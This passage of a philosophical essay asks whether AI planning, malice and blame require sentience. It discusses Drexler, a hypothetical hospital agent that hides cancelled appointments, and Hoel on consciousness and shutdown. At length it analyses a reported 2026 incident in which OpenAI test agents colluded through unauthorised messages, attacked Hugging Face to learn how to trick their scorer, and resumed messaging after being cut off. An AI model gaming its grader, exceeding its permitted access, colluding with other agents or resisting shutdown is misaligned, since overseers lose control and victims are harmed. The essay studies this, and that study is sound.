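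Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, raises a better objection. His *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) argues that people expect intelligent machines to look after themselves because every intelligent creature they know evolved. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and an organism that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so survival shapes everything about it. Training instead adjusts a network's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and normally does not reward the system for continuing to exist. Drexler compares training to breeding cattle for milk and docility, which leaves them less fit for life in the wild.

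He says the default result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone asks it to and otherwise pursues nothing. He points out that Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals applies only to systems that act on final goals. Being able to describe how someone might take over a bank does not give a system any tendency to do it.

Drexler's title claims more than he argues. He accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed and even self-preserving ways, either because they imitate the people who wrote their training text or because of how developers train and deploy them. He calls this contingent agency and thinks developers can prevent it more easily than they could remove a drive on which the rest of the system depended. He proposes that AI systems draw up and assess plans, that people choose among the plans, and that the systems carrying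 them out have limited authority and resources. He also expects harm from systems that do exactly what developers selected them for, such as social media algorithms that hold people's attention and addict some of them.

Defenders of Bostrom can reply that a user's request may supply the goal. An agent that works on a task for several days has a reason to stay in operation and gather whatever helps during that time, even if nothing selected it for survival. Companies also have commercial reasons to build agents that persist when they meet obstacles. Drexler and his opponents disagree about how often dangerous goals will arise and how easily people can prevent them, but neither side's answer depends on whether the systems feel anything.

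### What people may be afraid of

Someone who says she fears a machine's intentions may mean any of several things. Suppose a hospital tells a language agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent cancels the appointments of the patients who have waited longest.

The patients may be harmed whether or not the agent feels or represents anything. A bug in a simple booking program could have cancelled the same appointments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misalignment as AI systems pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever their developers intended. It also describes risks, such as mass unemployment, that do not require any single AI system to behave badly.

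The agent counts as planning to cancel the appointments only if it internally represents a shorter list and this leads it to choose cancellation as a means. Such an agent should leave the appointments alone if it predicts that cancelling them will not shorten the list. Unlike a bug, it may also hide the change if it predicts that the staff will restore the appointments when they notice. Grey and Segerie define deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs, which requires representation but not experience. Searle would say that such an agent only behaves as if it had a plan, but the hospital would need the same precautions either way.

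An agent that cancels patients' appointments to shorten a list is not malicious unless it wants them to suffer. Those who think that desire requires feeling will say that a machine without sentience cannot want this. Functionalists can say that it does if the patients' suffering is one of its basic goals, but even they may hesitate to call this malice, since hatred and spite seem to be partly feelings. An agent with such a goal would be extremely dangerous whether or not we call it malicious, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on such an agent. Grey and Segerie quote the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy, who said that good and evil are concepts that "don't really make sense" when applied to something so alien.

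Whether anyone could blame the agent depends on what blame requires. If the agent need only be able to recognise a reason not to cancel the appointments and act on it, the ability to represent things may be most of what it needs, though critics who think that machines do not act for reasons would deny that the agent could do this. If blame requires the capacity to feel guilty, or to suffer when reproached or punished, the agent must be sentient to deserve it. The hospital and the agent's developers can be at fault in either case.

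Finally, people may fear that nothing they say will move the machine to pity. This fear does depend on the machine's lack of sentience, because a system that feels nothing cannot feel sorry for anyone. But an agent can give weight to patients' suffering without feeling it, if its designers have managed to make that one of its goals. It would then reverse the cancellations when a patient explained how they had harmed her. Sentience also does not guarantee mercy, since cats are presumably sentient and still kill mice.

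### The motive of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two members of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

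According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they were looking for a general method of tricking the scorer into passing them.

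The evidence came from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system sort the reasons, sometimes several per agent, that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
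| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents mentioned both learning about the scorer and finding solutions, so these figures alone do not show that the first mattered more. The investigators' better argument is that many agents were already confident their tasks had no solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them.

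The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack, and did not have time to check carefully how it sorted the reasons. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. More generally, a chain of thought may not show what produced an action. Here, though, the agents' actions fit their written reasons fairly well, because the agents had spent days on other projects to trick the scorer before the attack began.

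The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They quickly worked out the answers that would prove success, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and as far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks. An explanation of the attack therefore has to include something in the agents that represented the scorer incorrectly, because how the scorer actually worked cannot explain it.

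Even so, the explanation need not use the word "motive". An investigator could write that the agents had the goal of passing, that they represented the scorer as checking for cheating, and that these states led them to look for information about it at Hugging Face. This explains as much as the original and supports the same predictions. For instance, an agent that learned there was no check should have submitted its answer and lost its main reason for joining. The new wording leaves out only the suggestion that the agents felt a desire to pass, and the transcripts are poor evidence of that. Some agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found the messages, but their models had learned from a great deal of text by excited people and could write this without feeling excited.

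Replacing "motive" with an account of the network's arithmetic would lose much more, because we could not tell from it whether the agents were after the answers or the scorer. The difference matters for prevention, because storing the answers somewhere safer might deter agents that want to steal them but would do little to deter those that want to know how the scorer works.

"Sacrifice" is harder to replace. Mother Jones reported that agents said they were "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". Some had risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget for its task, then wrote that its own utility might already be near zero and that sacrifice was "rational". In neutral terms, it gave up a small chance of passing so that others might learn something. "Sacrifice" also implies that the agent minded the loss, which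 nothing in the investigation establishes.

The records contain strong evidence of planning but little of malice. None of the seven kinds of reason was a wish to hurt Hugging Face. In a separate summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", even though many of them tried to deceive the scorer. The agents also responded to appeals on behalf of others. One agent was reluctant to run a test that would probably make it fail, and another urged it to do so because the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that fairness favoured running the test, and apparently ran it. Its response resembles being moved by sympathy, and it happened whether or not the agent felt anything.

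Whether the agents deserve blame is less clear. Wijk and colleagues say the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. At least one called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked for that agent's name so that people could honour "virtuous agents". If it deserves credit for refusing, the others presumably deserve blame for joining. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, so the differences in their behaviour may have come largely from what each had read. OpenAI later deactivated that model, which protects people from it but punishes it only if it had something to lose.

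The case also counts against relying too much on Drexler's idea of responsive agency. Nobody had trained the agents to survive in the wild, and they were responding to tasks that people had given them, but those tasks were enough to keep hundreds of them working for days on something their instructions ruled out. However, Drexler had said that such behaviour depends on particular conditions, and Wijk and colleagues identify several, including impossible tasks, large budgets and a way for the agents to communicate.

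### Whether consciousness would make AI more or less dangerous

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) that people would be safer if they could prove that AI systems are not conscious. He proposes designing networks to which no plausible theory of consciousness could apply, for example by making them more like giant lookup tables.

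Hoel starts from the common view that a being matters morally for its own sake only if it is conscious. A conscious AI, or one that thought it was conscious, might conclude that switching it off would wrong it. It might also decide that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's. Some utilitarians hold that the right action is whatever produces the most welfare, which might seem to justify replacing humanity if a vast number of AI systems could each be happier than any person. A system that knew it was not conscious could not appeal to its own welfare. Hoel imagines it reasoning that since it is provably non-conscious, it does not matter whether people shut it down. Its developers could also reset it or test it under harsh conditions without worrying about cruelty.

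These benefits come from what AI systems and people believe about consciousness. Hoel says that we may already live in a world of non-conscious AI, but that without proof we get none of the benefits. A non-conscious system convinced that it was conscious could reach the same conclusions about its own importance as a conscious one. A conscious system that wrongly believed it felt nothing might accept being shut down.

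Hoel's argument also applies mainly to systems that care about what is morally right. The machine that counts sand resists its engineers because it will count fewer grains if they switch it off, not because it thinks its welfare matters. A proof that it has no experience would not remove that reason. Likewise, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have sought information about the scorer if they had been given such a proof. Hoel accepts that a non-conscious AI could have unselfish reasons to resist shutdown, and that deception, misuse and systems that exploit flaws in their objectives would remain dangers.

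Someone could argue instead that a machine without feelings would be more dangerous. People often refrain from hurting others because they know what pain is like and can imagine the victim's. A machine with no experience might have an accurate theory of pain and still not understand why it is bad. Hoel notes that such a machine would know it might be missing something fundamental about life, and hopes this uncertainty would make it cautious. But the uncertainty could equally lead the machine to dismiss human suffering as irrelevant.

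Feelings can restrain people, but they also lead people to take revenge and to fight for their lives. A machine that could suffer might resent how people had treated it or dread being switched off. So sentience could make a machine safer or more dangerous, depending on what it felt and how those feelings affected its goals. Consciousness would have a more direct effect if a system needed it to plan well, because a machine without it would then be less capable. Nobody has shown that planning well requires consciousness, and the evidence that networks can look ahead in chess and plan in Sokoban counts against the simplest version of that idea, unless those networks are conscious.

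### Mistaking a fault for malice, and a plan for a fault

People easily see intentions where there are none. Bostrom's example is a driver who says her car really didn't want to start. Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review, did not find Searle reassuring because he thought the greater danger was already here, in people's habit of treating computers as though they believed and desired things. Someone who saw the attack on Hugging Face as an act of hatred might search the model for hostility and overlook the impossible tasks. She might also blame the agents for decisions that people at OpenAI had made about the test.

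A machine that feels no desire can still have a plan that someone needs to stop. Unlike a car with a faulty part, a system that pursues a goal may find another way when one is blocked. Some of OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system they were using, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests the next day, and by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. They did not need to remember the earlier messages, because many of the new agents also had impossible tasks and a reason to look for help.

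An investigator can guard against both mistakes by changing what a system predicts and seeing whether its behaviour changes. For the agents at OpenAI, the obvious experiment would have been to tell some of them that nobody would check their transcripts for cheating and see whether they still joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had already deactivated it.
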